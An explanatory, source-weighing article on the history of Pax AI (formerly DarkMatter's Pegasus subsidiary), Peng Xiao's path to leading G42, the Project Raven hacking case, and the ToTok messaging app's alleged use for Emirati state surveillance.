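# Peng Xiao's Pax AI and its merger into G42

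## DarkMatter, Pegasus and Peng Xiao before G42

Pax AI was a data-mining company in Abu Dhabi that became part of Group 42 (G42), an Emirati artificial-intelligence group. Peng Xiao, who had led Pax AI, now runs G42. The history matters because G42 now works with American companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI, and because press and congressional accounts tie Pax AI, Xiao or both to DarkMatter, a contractor whose staff hacked phones and computers for the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

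According to press reports, Pax AI was a later name for Pegasus, DarkMatter's data-analysis subsidiary. The subsidiary is unrelated to the well-known Pegasus spyware sold by the Israeli firm NSO Group.

### DarkMatter

Faisal al-Bannai, an Emirati businessman who had done well reselling mobile phones, founded DarkMatter. *UAE cyber firm DarkMatter slowly steps out of the shadows* (Gambrell, 2018), an Associated Press report, dates the founding to 2015; other accounts give 2014. The public first heard of the company in November 2015, when al-Bannai gave a keynote speech at a Dubai conference on future cities (The Intercept, 2016).

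By early 2018 DarkMatter had about 650 employees. Al-Bannai told visiting reporters that the company was entirely privately owned and that government agencies made up 80 percent of its customers, but he would not name the agencies. Gambrell noted that many people suspected one was the Signals Intelligence Agency, which had registered offices in the same building as DarkMatter and is the Emirati counterpart of the US National Security Agency (NSA).

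DarkMatter said it did only defensive work. Al-Bannai said that it took no part in offensive hacking and kept no stock of undisclosed software flaws, and he pointed to its secure mobile phone as a sign of its defensive focus. He openly acknowledged hiring former NSA and Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) staff, and said he wanted them for their experience. He left decisions about privacy and surveillance to the governments that bought the technology.

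Some people doubted this account from early on. In 2016 several sources told The Intercept that DarkMatter was building the means to hack and track practically anyone in the UAE. An Italian security researcher, Simone Margaritelli, wrote that a recruiter had described much the same plan while trying to hire him. Al-Bannai denied it. Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab, a digital surveillance research group at the University of Toronto, told Gambrell that DarkMatter's closeness to the government and the background of its staff worried him. These were grounds for suspicion, but the public evidence at that stage was limited to the claims of unnamed insiders and Margaritelli's account.

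### Project Raven and the American case

The evidence became much stronger in January 2019, when the Reuters reporters Christopher Bing and Joel Schectman published an investigation of a secret Emirati hacking unit called Project Raven. They interviewed more than a dozen former American intelligence operatives. Only Lori Stroud, who had worked at the NSA, let them use her name.

Bing later discussed the findings on the podcast Malicious Life. The project began in 2008, when Good Harbor Consulting, a security consultancy, developed it under another name. By the end of 2010 Good Harbor had handed control to CyberPoint, a contractor founded in Baltimore, which brought former NSA and CIA employees to a converted mansion in Abu Dhabi. New arrivals first heard that their mission was to defend Emirati networks against foreign attack. In a second briefing, managers told a smaller group that the first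 was a cover story to repeat to anyone who asked, and that the unit's real job was to collect intelligence by breaking into other people's devices and accounts.

The recruits had expected some of the targets, such as the Islamic State. But by Bing's account, the unit did not distinguish between terrorist suspects, prominent critics and foreign leaders whom Abu Dhabi saw as rivals. It targeted the Emirati human rights activist Ahmed Mansoor, the British journalist Rori Donaghy and a Saudi women's rights campaigner, as well as senior politicians in Qatar, Turkey and Oman. In 2015 DarkMatter took control of the unit from CyberPoint. At least eight of the Americans quit as their Emirati managers grew more secretive. Stroud stayed until 2017, when she found American journalists in the target files, complained to her superiors and lost her job.

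Nearly all of that came from former insiders speaking anonymously, but the US government has since put the core of it on the record. On 14 September 2021 federal prosecutors filed charges against three former managers of the unit, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, all of whom had earlier worked for US intelligence or the US military. The US Department of Justice's *Information*, the charging document, accuses them of conspiracy to break American arms-export rules and conspiracy to commit computer hacking and access device fraud, which here means the use of stolen logins and passwords. Prosecutors say both conspiracies ran from about December 2015 to November 2019.

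The arms-export count applied to hacking because American rules treat helping a foreign government to hack as a "defense service", which requires State Department approval. CyberPoint had that approval, but it did not carry over to DarkMatter, a separate, foreign company. HSToday's *Three Former U.S. Intelligence Community and Military Personnel*, a repost of most of the Justice Department's announcement, records that the men's American employer had repeatedly warned its staff about this. The three still took DarkMatter's offer of higher pay in January 2016 and never applied for a licence. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, noted that prosecutors had not previously charged hacking as a breach of these rules.

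The case did not go to trial. In the US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, the men admitted the government's statement of facts under oath, and prosecutors agreed to drop the case after three years against any of them who kept to the terms. Baier agreed to pay $750,000, Adams $600,000 and Gericke $335,000, a total of $1,685,000. They gave up their US security clearances and agreed never to seek new ones or work again for an Emirati security, intelligence or military body. The agreement left them without convictions, though their admissions stand. Lawfare called this kind of agreement rare and extraordinarily lenient.

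The charging document refers to DarkMatter only as "U.A.E. CO", and to a team inside it as Cyber Intelligence-Operations. A Reuters story, published by Fox Business as *Ex-US intelligence operatives in UAE hacking case to cooperate with FBI*, identified the three men as members of Project Raven. A later government notice, the US Department of State's *Administrative Debarment under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022), names DarkMatter as their employer from January 2016 to November 2019. According to the notice, the UAE government moved its contracts from CyberPoint to DarkMatter in late 2015 and early 2016, close to the date in the Reuters account. The notice also describes systems that gave the UAE government's intelligence services access to tens of millions of devices. As a further penalty, the State Department barred the three men from the American arms trade until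 the summer of 2025, with no automatic reinstatement after that.

Al-Bannai told reporters in January 2018 that DarkMatter did no offensive hacking, but according to the government's account, the company's employees had by then been hacking for the UAE for two years. The victims' identities are less certain. Prosecutors referred to victims around the world without naming any, so the claim that they included activists, journalists and politicians still depends on Reuters and its sources.

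Loujain Alhathloul, a Saudi activist who campaigned for women's right to drive and is said to be on that list, is suing DarkMatter and the three men in the US District Court for the District of Oregon, alleging that the UAE hired them to target her and other perceived dissidents. The court's *Opinion and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2025), issued in August 2025, dismissed part of the case and let the rest go ahead. The digital-rights group EFF welcomed the ruling. At that stage a judge decides only whether the claims can proceed, not whether they are true.

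Neither the charging document nor the State Department notice mentions Pegasus or Peng Xiao. Little can be inferred from this, since prosecutors disguised the name of every company in the case. But they did describe the team that did the hacking, which was Cyber Intelligence-Operations, a group within DarkMatter itself.

### What Pegasus sold

Pegasus was in a different and much more public business. It sold software that combines very large amounts of data from many sources and lets analysts search the data, find patterns and display the results. DarkMatter's press releases called this an "all-source" platform, an intelligence term for analysis that combines every available kind of information. In its sales pitch, the company claimed the platform could handle billions of data points a day and produce results in close to real time.

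The best-documented customer is Dubai Police. On 18 December 2016 DarkMatter announced a memorandum of understanding with the force, which TradeArabia's *UAE cyber security firm partners with Dubai Police* (2016) reported the same day. Pegasus was to supply the data platform, build tools on it to help "solve and prevent crime", and assist the police in running it. The two sides had already worked together for some weeks in Dubai Future Accelerators, a government programme that placed technology companies alongside public agencies. DarkMatter's own release, *Pegasus* (2016), describes the product as collecting, processing, managing, analysing and visualising data, but does not specify where the data would come from.

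The memorandum of understanding seems to have led to real business, because Gambrell reported in February 2018 that Pegasus had a "big data" contract with Dubai Police. Al-Bannai said the police might, for example, pool hours of surveillance video to follow a person's movements around the emirate. The UAE had plenty of such video. Gambrell described cameras that photographed licence plates at petrol stations, and a shopping mall where customers could find their parked cars through the surveillance system.

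In April 2017, Pegasus signed a second agreement, this time with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker. According to the press release carried by Zawya (2017), the two companies planned to combine Pegasus's analysis software with the cloud systems that Huawei sold to public-security agencies, and to market the result to cities. They signed at a Huawei conference in Dubai on "safe cities", the industry's term for urban camera and sensor networks that feed police command centres. The release does not name any city that had bought the joint product.

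The clearest difference between this and Project Raven is how the data reaches the analyst. Raven's operators took it from phones and accounts without the owners' permission, which made their work a crime under American law. In al-Bannai's example, the police already have the footage from cameras in plain view, and Pegasus's software makes it far easier to use. Raven may also have done its own analysis rather than depend on a sister company, since Bing told Malicious Life that the unit's mansion had a section for filtering and analysing stolen material.

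Surveillance and hacking differ in method and in law, though the difference may not matter much to the person being watched. A system that can follow anyone across a city is a surveillance system, whoever owns the cameras, so it is fair to describe Pegasus as a supplier of surveillance technology to the police. The press releases and American legal documents show that Pegasus and the hacking team belonged to the same corporate group at the same time, under the same founder, but they do not support calling Pegasus itself a hacking firm.

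### Peng Xiao's career to 2018

Xiao came to Abu Dhabi from commercial software. He studied in the United States and then worked at MicroStrategy, a listed company in Virginia whose products let businesses query and chart their own data. The Wire China, a news site that covers Chinese business, cites his LinkedIn page for his post there as chief technology officer. Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi's *Peng Xiao*, a biography from a hospital that he chairs, adds two titles, senior executive vice president and chief information officer. Gulf Business' *Peng Xiao* lists the same three titles in such similar wording that both probably draw on one official biography, and credits him with more than a decade in the industry. The record of his MicroStrategy years therefore comes mostly from Xiao himself or organisations he works with, though it is consistent and nobody appears to dispute it.

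According to The Wire China, Xiao became chief executive of Pegasus in 2015, the same year it opened a Beijing subsidiary. Two company documents, the Dubai Police announcement of December 2016 and the Huawei announcement of April 2017, confirm his title and quote him on data platforms and how customers might use them. The first also quotes al-Bannai as head of DarkMatter, which confirms the corporate relationship. Xiao therefore ran a DarkMatter subsidiary while another part of the company was hacking for the state.

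As chief executive of a subsidiary, Xiao might have known everything about DarkMatter's hacking team or very little. DarkMatter kept the team secret, and under CyberPoint, Raven's managers had used a cover story even with some of their own colleagues. Xiao's background in data analysis fits the product that Pegasus sold, but it isn't evidence of whether he knew about Raven.

### G42 and Sheikh Tahnoon

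G42 was founded in 2018. The Wire China names its founder as Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a member of Abu Dhabi's ruling family and the UAE's national security adviser. He is also the group's chairman and controlling shareholder. Other investors include the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, the American private equity firm Silver Lake, and Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in 2024. In July 2026, the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors.

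Sheikh Tahnoon still held the security post in October 2026 and was also Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi (The National, *Sheikh Tahnoon holds talks with US venture capitalist David Fialkow*, 2026). He therefore controls G42 while serving as a senior security official of the state that employed DarkMatter. Xiao was still G42's group chief executive that month, when he spoke at a conference in Dubai (Abigael, *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*, The National, 2026).

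## How Pax AI became part of G42

No known public document records a merger between Pax AI and G42, and the date, price and terms of any deal remain unknown. Pegasus probably became Pax AI in 2019. G42 appears to have taken over a former DarkMatter unit sometime after January 2019, and that unit may well have been Pax AI. Peng Xiao was running G42 by the first days of January 2020.

Accounts of G42's origins tend to treat all this as a single event. It could have been as many as four, and each would need its own proof:

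- A change of name leaves the company and its owner as they were. A registry entry with both names under one company number would prove it.
- A transfer gives the unit a new owner. Proof would be a sale agreement, an announcement by either side, or share registers from before and after.
- In a legal merger, one company absorbs another, which then stops existing as a separate legal entity. The registry would record the closure, and the surviving company would take on the other's assets and debts.
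- Two companies can share a chief executive without having the same owner. Dated statements from both companies would prove that they shared one, but would leave the ownership open.

### From Pegasus to Pax AI

The clearest statement that Pegasus and Pax AI were one firm is in *Le polémique sur l'application chiffrée TOTOK accusée de construire un narratif trompeur*, written around the start of 2023 at EGE, a French business-intelligence school. Its subject is ToTok, a messaging app that American officials described as an Emirati spying tool. According to the study, Pegasus both took the name Pax AI and separated from DarkMatter in 2019.

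EGE's account of the connection between the companies relies on an analysis of the businesses around ToTok that Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab published on 2 January 2020. According to EGE, Marczak found that Pegasus LLC had been reorganised as well as renamed. That leaves some doubt about whether Pax AI was the same legal entity or a new company that took on Pegasus's staff and products, and EGE cites no registry number that would settle the question.

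The study's dates also need some caution. In one passage it dates the start of ToTok's American success to September 2021, but elsewhere it dates Apple and Google's removal of the app from their stores to December 2019. The year it gives for the change of name may be right, but it needs a better source.

Other accounts are consistent with the identification of Pax AI with Pegasus but don't confirm it. Engadget's *Messaging app ToTok is reportedly a spying tool for the UAE* (2019), which summarizes the New York Times investigation of ToTok, describes Pax AI as a data-mining company with links to DarkMatter, Pegasus's parent. Pax AI's offices were in a building that DarkMatter had only recently left. Pegasus was also in the data-mining business, and Xiao ran both companies.

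The later New York Times article *Inside U.S. Efforts to Untangle an A.I. Giant's Ties to China* (Mazzetti and Wong, 2023) describes Pegasus as one of Xiao's earlier ventures, owned by DarkMatter, and separately describes Pax AI as a firm that he ran. It does not connect the two names, so a reader could easily take them for two companies. The article does not contradict Marczak, but it cannot count as a second source for the name change.

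Pax AI was probably Pegasus under a new name, though the old name survived in China. In December 2023, The Wire China reported that corporate records still listed Xiao as executive director of the Beijing subsidiary, Pegasus Technology Beijing.

### The break-up of DarkMatter

Marczak said in an interview with Malicious Life that the Reuters investigation of DarkMatter led the UAE authorities to reorganise the company and send its units to various other firms. G42 seemed to have received one of them.

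Marczak hedged both points, using "apparently" for the reorganisation and "it appears" for G42's part in it. He did not name the unit or give a date. It was most likely Pax AI, because Pax AI had reportedly left DarkMatter in 2019 and its chief executive went to G42, but this identification is an inference from his remarks.

The podcast's host, Ran Levi, wrongly told listeners that G42 had changed its name in 2019 to Breej Holding, the company listed in Apple's app store as ToTok's developer. In the same episode his guest, Marczak, treated Breej and G42 as separate companies, and G42 was still doing business under its own name in 2020. Levi also described G42 as largely made up of government hackers, but nothing in Marczak's quoted remarks supports this. Marczak spoke of one unit, and if that unit was Pax AI, its known business was data analysis.

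DarkMatter still existed after its units began to leave. On 5 February 2020 it responded to an inquiry under its own name, denying any part in developing or distributing ToTok (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Response from DarkMatter*, 2020). The break-up therefore either took more than a year after the Reuters investigation or left part of the company in place.

G42 told the Associated Press, which was reporting on ToTok, that it "has no connection to DarkMatter, whatsoever", in a reply carried by the Canadian news site iNFOnews. The company did not answer further questions. Its denial is in the present tense and mentions neither Pegasus nor Pax AI. If the unit had already left DarkMatter, G42 could have owned it and still regarded the statement as true.

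American legislators later took the opposite view. In a letter to the US Commerce Department dated 3 January 2024, Mike Gallagher, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), called DarkMatter a "corporate affiliate" of G42. He did not describe any shareholding or common parent that would make it one. He also described Pegasus as a current subsidiary of DarkMatter, more than four years after it had reportedly left, and did not mention Pax AI or a merger. The letter is therefore an unreliable source on the corporate history, though its other concerns may be valid.

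Chinese company records offer firmer evidence of a connection between Pegasus and G42. The Wire China found that Li Xiaoxu, the general manager of the G42 subsidiary Beijing Qingzi Future Network Technology, was also the supervisor of Pegasus's Beijing company. Under Chinese company law, a supervisor is an officer who monitors the directors and managers. The shared officer means that the ties between the two businesses went beyond Xiao's own career, though it does not prove common ownership.

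### Xiao's appointment at G42

The earliest dated evidence that Xiao led G42 is an Associated Press report on ToTok, which The Star ran on 3 January 2020 as *Co-creator defends suspected UAE spying app called ToTok* (2020). In the version the Samoa Observer printed, the agency identified Xiao as G42's chief executive and wrote that he had run Pegasus "for years". On 15 January, the trade publication GIM International also quoted him as chief executive in *Abu Dhabi-based AI Firm Acquires Geospatial Company Bayanat* (2020).

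These reports give the latest date by which he could have started, but he may have started much earlier. Asia Times reports that he was at Pegasus from 2015 to 2018 and became G42's chief executive in 2018, the year it was founded. At the other extreme, Ithildin's online dossier *G42* dates his post as group chief executive to October 2020 but provides no document to support the date. It also places him at the company from its founding.

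Xiao was already speaking for G42 as its chief executive in January 2020, so he cannot have first taken charge that October. October 2020 could be when he received a new title. G42 was buying other companies at the time, and a holding company with several businesses often has a group chief executive above the heads of each one. Xiao's title was Group Chief Executive Officer by April 2021, when Silver Lake (2021) announced its investment in G42, but whether he received it in October 2020 is unconfirmed.

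If Xiao left Pegasus in 2018, and Pegasus became Pax AI only in 2019, he left before the company took that name. Yet Mazzetti and Wong wrote that he ran Pax AI, in a passage about a 2019 American intelligence assessment. He may have led G42 and Pax AI at the same time, or one of the dates may be wrong. If he held both jobs, that would suggest the two companies coordinated closely, but it would not show that G42 owned Pax AI.

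According to the Associated Press, the registry of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone with its own company law, listed only one director for G42, Hamad Khalfan al-Shamsi. Marczak identified him as the public relations manager of Sheikh Tahnoon's office. The filing does not resolve the matter either, because Xiao could run the company without being listed as a director.

### When the transfer could have happened

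In February 2018 the Associated Press still described Pegasus as part of DarkMatter. The next definite date is 22 December 2019, when The New York Times published its ToTok investigation, *It Seemed Like a Popular Chat App. It's Secretly a Spy Tool*. According to a photo caption in that article, Pax AI had its own offices in Abu Dhabi's Aldar building, which also housed the UAE's signals intelligence agency. The Times thus treated Pax AI as a distinct firm at the end of 2019.

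G42 could already have owned Pax AI by then, since subsidiaries often keep their own names and offices. It could equally have bought the company later. Pax AI may also have left DarkMatter and joined G42 in two separate steps, with another owner in between.

EGE notes that the Times updated its article on 14 August 2020 with material on the reorganisation of DarkMatter and Pax AI into a conglomerate built around cyber defence. EGE does not name the conglomerate. The update suggests that reporters knew of a wider restructuring by that summer, but it gives no date for a transfer to G42.

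A purchase announcement would help show how Pax AI joined G42, and G42 did publicise other deals. In January 2020 it announced the acquisition of Bayanat, a mapping company that grew out of the UAE's military survey department. The Silver Lake release of April 2021 lists two more acquisitions from the previous year, the IT services company Injazat and the data-centre operator Khazna, but does not mention Pax AI. One possible explanation is that G42 never bought Pax AI in the ordinary sense. Marczak's account implies that the UAE authorities simply assigned DarkMatter's units to new owners, in which case there may have been no price to disclose.

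A registry entry would be even better evidence, but none showing Pax AI's ownership has been found. The Associated Press used the Abu Dhabi Global Market database to establish that G42 was the sole registered shareholder of the company behind ToTok. Records for two of the firms under scrutiny disappeared from the site after suspicions about the app emerged and returned only after a reporter asked about them. A spokeswoman blamed a "data migration" problem.

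The case for a legal merger is weaker than the case for a transfer, because it would require evidence that Pax AI ceased to exist as a company. At least one part of the old Pegasus business survived, since Pegasus Technology Beijing was still in the corporate records in late 2023. Gallagher's letter lists it among G42's "subsidiaries and affiliates" without specifying which it was. The Abu Dhabi company may have ceased to exist, but the legal form of the change of control is unknown, and "merger" is for now a convenient word for it.

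### Is Presight AI the successor?

If Pax AI's business survived inside G42, it is most likely in Presight AI, the group's data-analysis company, which listed on the Abu Dhabi stock exchange in March 2023. The Wire China reported that Presight's chief technology officer, Zhou Xiaodong, had worked at both Pegasus and MicroStrategy, as Xiao had. Zhou said in 2023 that law enforcement was Presight's "main pillar", and the company's customers included the police in the Maldives. Pegasus had sold data analysis to Dubai Police.

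Presight and DarkMatter also described their products in similar terms. Presight's listing announcement, which TRENDS MENA published as *Presight to list on ADX*, describes a platform that feeds "all-source data" into AI software to help clients make decisions. DarkMatter had called the Pegasus product an "all-source" platform. However, the expression is common in intelligence work, and two companies could use it without sharing any code.

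Presight dates its own origin later. In the listing announcement, its chairman, Mansoor Al Mansoori, said that G42's data company was "initially conceived in 2020". The timeline in Presight's *Company Overview* begins in 2022, and Zawya's *PRESIGHT AI HOLDING PLC* gives the incorporation date as 12 December 2022. Zawya names Group 42 Holding as the parent and lists some of Presight's subsidiaries, none of which is called Pax AI or Pegasus.

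In the same listing announcement, Presight took credit for work on the UAE's response to COVID-19 and for helping to manage visitors at Expo 2020 Dubai, which closed in March 2022. An older business must have done that work before the holding company was incorporated. It could have been Pax AI under yet another name, or a unit that G42 built from scratch with a few former Pegasus employees.

Presight's 2023 prospectus may contain the answer, because companies that sell shares to the public normally have to explain how they acquired their operations. Neither The Wire China nor the House committee cites it for a link to Pax AI. The available evidence shows that Presight shares a market and at least one senior engineer with the old Pegasus. A transfer of contracts, software or the company itself is plausible but unproven.

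### Xiao's official biographies

Xiao's published biographies do not fill the gap. The one from Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi covers his research work at MicroStrategy, his partnerships with large American companies and his seat on Abu Dhabi's AI council, but mentions neither Pegasus nor Pax AI. Shorter versions from M42, a healthcare company that Xiao chairs, and ADIPEC, an energy conference, also name only MicroStrategy as a previous employer. The Gulf Business profile goes straight from MicroStrategy to G42.

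Mazzetti and Wong write that, according to his LinkedIn page, Xiao left MicroStrategy in 2014, four years before G42 was founded. He ran Pegasus for at least part of that time.

The official biographies describe an older and less senior job at some length, so lack of space doesn't convincingly explain the omission. G42 may prefer not to advertise a connection with DarkMatter, although neither Xiao nor the company has publicly explained why the biographies leave out when he left Pegasus and whether he brought the business with him.

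## What ties Pax AI and G42 to surveillance

The claim that G42 inherited a surveillance business from Pax AI rests largely on ToTok, a free messaging app launched in Abu Dhabi in August 2019. ToTok is said to have gathered its users' data for the UAE government and to have had ties to both companies. G42 confirmed that it held shares in ToTok, but the account of what the government did with the app comes mainly from unnamed American officials.

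Most UAE residents come from other countries, and the government blocked calls on WhatsApp, Skype and FaceTime. ToTok let residents call home for free, and state-linked media promoted it. Giacomo Ziani, its Italian co-founder, claimed two million downloads in under two months.

Ziani told the Associated Press that the telecoms regulator had approved ToTok quickly because its small market share posed little threat to the two state-controlled phone companies. That is possible, but ToTok was growing so fast that it was unlikely to stay small.

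### Did ToTok collect data for the government?

On 22 December 2019 The New York Times reported that ToTok was a spying tool the Emirati government used to try to track every conversation, movement, relationship, appointment, sound and image of the people who installed it. The report relied on American officials familiar with a classified intelligence assessment and on the newspaper's own investigation of the app and its developers. Because the assessment is classified, outsiders can't tell whether American intelligence saw data reaching an Emirati agency or inferred it from other evidence.

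Patrick Wardle, a security researcher and former NSA employee, published the technical evidence in *Mass Surveillance, is an (un)Complicated Business* (2019). He examined the app's iPhone version at the Times's request. He installed it on a phone from which he had removed Apple's restrictions, then passed its traffic through a program that let him read what the app sent.

Much of ToTok's code came from YeeCall, a Chinese calling app. YeeCall's name appeared throughout the program, and one of ToTok's servers directed the app to a YeeCall address. Wardle thought ToTok's publisher might simply have licensed the code or hired YeeCall to adapt it, which would have been a quick way to produce a full-featured app.

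ToTok asked for access to the microphone, camera, contacts, calendar, photos and location. Once a user allowed access to contacts, the app tried to upload the entire address book to ToTok's server. Wardle's phone held two contacts, and the upload included their names, phone numbers and employer. The app also sent the phone's exact coordinates to a weather service to provide local forecasts. Wardle found no malware, no hidden entry point and no attempt to exploit flaws in the phone's software. Each permission had a plausible use in a chat app and required the user's approval.

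Wardle argued that, if the officials were right about ToTok's purpose, the app was so clever because it was ordinary. A government could block the popular apps, offer a free replacement and wait for people to hand over their data. Hacking phones costs far more. EGE cites Wardle's figure of $2.5 million for a tool for breaking into a target's Android phone. Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab similarly told the Associated Press that people were in effect installing the spyware themselves.

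Wardle could see what left the phone but not who read it afterwards. He had little time to study the code, and he could not establish whether ToTok used end-to-end encryption, which would have prevented the company from reading messages. He therefore did not confirm that anyone could read or listen to conversations. But the app did send the user's address book in a form that ToTok's server could read. With enough users, those address books would have been enough to map who knew whom across much of the country.

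According to EGE, ToTok's privacy policy allowed it to share personal data with other companies in its group and with government agencies. ToTok could therefore have given users' data to the government without breaking its own terms. Many companies have similar clauses, and they do not show that ToTok shared anything.

In Kumar and Salim's *Free video calls app ToTok will be back on Google, Apple stores* (2019), an interview in the Dubai newspaper Khaleej Times, Ziani called the accusation a "complete fabrication" and described ToTok as an independent start-up with no ties to the government. He told the Associated Press that ToTok did not collect conversation data and requested only the same access as other communication apps. Wardle's findings broadly support his claim about access but don't settle whether ToTok collected conversation data.

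Ziani also quoted Wardle's conclusion that the app "simply does what it claims to do". He left out the next part, where Wardle explained how useful such an app would be for mass surveillance. Wardle told Malicious Life that Ziani had taken his words out of context and that this made ToTok's developers look more guilty.

The UAE's Telecommunications Regulatory Authority responded on 27 December with a statement, reported by The National, that Emirati regulations prohibit "any kind of data breach and unlawful interception" and that certified apps, including ToTok, had to meet strict privacy standards. The New Arab's *UAE denies spying on users via popular Totok messaging app* quotes another part of the statement, in which the regulator called espionage a punishable crime. The regulator described the law but did not directly answer the Times's report. A ban on unlawful interception also does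 not rule out interception that the state has authorised.

A US diplomat told the Associated Press that embassy and consular staff in the UAE had received orders to remove ToTok from government devices, but only after the Times published its article. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Surveillance of individuals in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and globally* (2019), an entry in a register of cyber incidents, calls ToTok a government mass surveillance tool but lists the UAE as a "suspected" sponsor. "Suspected" fits the public evidence better. ToTok collected data that would have been valuable to an intelligence service, and American officials said the Emirati government was using it, but nobody has published proof that the data reached an Emirati agency.

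### The app stores' response

Apple and Google removed ToTok on 19 and 20 December 2019, after the Times's reporters asked them about it. According to EGE, Google cited unspecified policy violations and Apple said it was still investigating. A Google spokesperson told Fortune (2019) that the company acted when it found behaviour that broke its rules.

In its first public reply, ToTok blamed a "technical issue" and called the spying allegations rumours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Popular United Arab Emirates chat app ToTok is a government spy tool*. Within days, Ziani complained to Kumar and Salim that Apple and Google had acted prematurely on false accusations, which is hard to reconcile with a technical fault.

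The National reported that Google restored an updated version of ToTok in early January 2020, while the app remained unavailable from Apple. Google removed it again on 14 February, according to Engadget's *Google pulls alleged UAE spying app ToTok from the Play Store, again* (2020).

EGE's attribution of that removal to the app's commercial failure is doubtful. Google's security scanner was also displaying a warning that ToTok spied on users' personal data and should be uninstalled. ToTok accused the two American companies of abusing their dominance of the app market. It kept distributing the app elsewhere, and Huawei's store still offered it in January 2023.

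Neither Apple nor Google appears to have published the results of its review. The removals show that both companies had concerns, and Google's warning suggests its concerns were serious, but neither the removals nor the warning adds public evidence about what the Emirati government received.

### Who owned ToTok?

Marczak traced the people behind ToTok through app-store listings, security certificates and company registers. He found that the app had previously been called Group 42 IM, and he told Malicious Life that the same team had probably developed it under both names. EGE, drawing on his research, dates the renaming to July 2019, the month before the official launch.

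Apple's store listing named Breej Holding as the developer, while Google's gave an address in Singapore. Marczak looked up Breej in the register of Abu Dhabi Global Market, where G42 was also registered, and found that its sole director was Hassan al-Rumaithi.

He then found a voter record for a man of that name. The date of birth matched that of a mixed martial arts fighter whom news reports described as the adopted son of Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser and G42's chairman. Because both the name and birth date match, mistaken identity is unlikely.

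The security certificates used by the app's code led Marczak to another company, ToTok Technology. Its sole director was Osama al-Ahdali, an executive at Sheikh Tahnoon's company Royal Group. G42's only registered director managed public relations for the sheikh's office. Marczak treated Breej, ToTok Technology and G42 as separate companies, all linked to people around Sheikh Tahnoon.

Shareholdings link G42 to ToTok more directly. G42, the only registered shareholder of ToTok Technology, confirmed its holding in an email to the Associated Press. Singapore records showed that a related company, ToTok Pte, also had a single shareholder, Manoj Paul, who described himself on LinkedIn as G42's general counsel and head of group operations. He declined to speak to the agency.

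Ziani had worked for G42 too. EGE reports that Marczak found old copies of Ziani's online profiles, which still listed him as a G42 marketing and communications manager in December 2019. Later that month, someone changed the profiles to say he had been a ToTok co-founder since August.

His own account of the company also changed. He told Kumar and Salim that ToTok had two private local investors, that it had only borrowed Breej's Apple developer account, and that claims it had copied YeeCall were "categorically false". A few days later he told the Associated Press that ToTok partly used YeeCall's code and that he had met his co-founder, a former YeeCall executive, through G42, which he described as a business "incubator". He also said ToTok had another substantial investor, whom he would not name, but the register listed only G42.

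G42's ownership is therefore the best-documented part of the case. It also undermines Ziani's description of ToTok as a start-up with no ties to the government, since Sheikh Tahnoon, the national security adviser, controlled G42. Ziani told the Associated Press that he had not known about the links to Tahnoon, which may be true because he was a marketing manager, but the evidence of ownership does not depend on what he knew.

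ToTok's connection to DarkMatter is less certain. The Times, citing technical analysis and interviews with security experts, wrote that Breej was most likely a front company affiliated with DarkMatter. The company filings that Marczak described instead point to people close to Sheikh Tahnoon. DarkMatter's denial to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre is consistent with those filings, since G42 could have run ToTok without DarkMatter.

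Marczak also told Malicious Life about an older link between Sheikh Tahnoon and surveillance. In 2012, he and other researchers investigated spyware used against an Emirati activist and traced it to the Italian company Hacking Team and to the sheikh's offices in the UAE. Documents later leaked from Hacking Team showed that an entity headed by the sheikh had bought licences to spy on 1,000 people at once, he said. These events predate G42 and do not involve Pax AI, but they make it harder to treat the sheikh's place in ToTok's ownership as an ordinary investment.

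### Pax AI's link to ToTok

The New York Times called Pax AI "a data mining firm linked to ToTok" and wrote that it "appears to be tied to DarkMatter". Pax AI's address in the same building as the signals intelligence agency is consistent with a close relationship between the two, but it is weak evidence on its own because an office building can have many tenants.

The servers that Wardle identified in ToTok's traffic carried the names of ToTok, YeeCall, a weather service and the Chinese company Alibaba's cloud business. None carried Pax AI's name, but this does not rule out a transfer to Pax AI after the data reached ToTok.

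The firmest connection comes from G42's own website, which listed Pax AI as a subsidiary at the start of January 2020, according to the Associated Press. Pax AI had therefore joined G42 by then, though the terms and legal form of the transfer remain unknown. The agency also found that Pax AI's job advertisements mentioned Pegasus, and Ziani used the two names interchangeably when he spoke to its reporter. Both findings corroborate Marczak's account of the name change.

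ToTok and Pax AI were therefore both part of G42 at that point, and ToTok's privacy policy allowed it to share data within its group. EGE adds that Pax AI had the data-processing and storage skills to handle the volume of information an app like ToTok could collect. This makes a transfer of data possible, but no contract, server record or named witness has emerged to show that Pax AI received or analysed ToTok's data.

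G42's denial of any connection to DarkMatter may have been literally true, but it looks misleading next to a website that listed a former DarkMatter subsidiary. The Associated Press also found LinkedIn profiles of other former DarkMatter and Pegasus employees who had moved to G42.

### Did G42 take in a surveillance business?

ToTok does not fit the description well, because G42 does not seem to have acquired it from DarkMatter or anyone else. The app carried G42's name before it was renamed ToTok, and G42 may have commissioned it from the start. If the American assessment was right, G42 owned a company whose product was used for state surveillance, which is a more serious charge than inheriting one.

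When Pax AI was called Pegasus, it supplied Dubai Police with software that, according to DarkMatter's founder, could help them follow people on camera. G42 therefore took over an outside company that had supplied surveillance technology, even if Ziani described ToTok accurately. There is still no direct public evidence for the stronger claim that Pax AI analysed ToTok users' data for Emirati intelligence.

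Peng Xiao's role in ToTok is also unclear. He was running G42 by January 2020, when it held the ToTok shares and listed Pax AI as a subsidiary, and a chief executive would normally know about both. But the company filings name other people as directors, and sources disagree about whether he was already in charge when developers were building the app in 2019. Neither Marczak nor the Associated Press reported that Xiao ordered anyone to build ToTok, collect its users' data or give that data to the security services, and no public document shows that he did.

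## What the history meant for scrutiny of G42's leaders

By 2023 G42 wanted Nvidia's most advanced chips, and the US government had to decide whether to let the company have them. Peng Xiao's past became part of that decision. American officials, legislators and reporters had two separate worries about him and his company, but often treated them as one.

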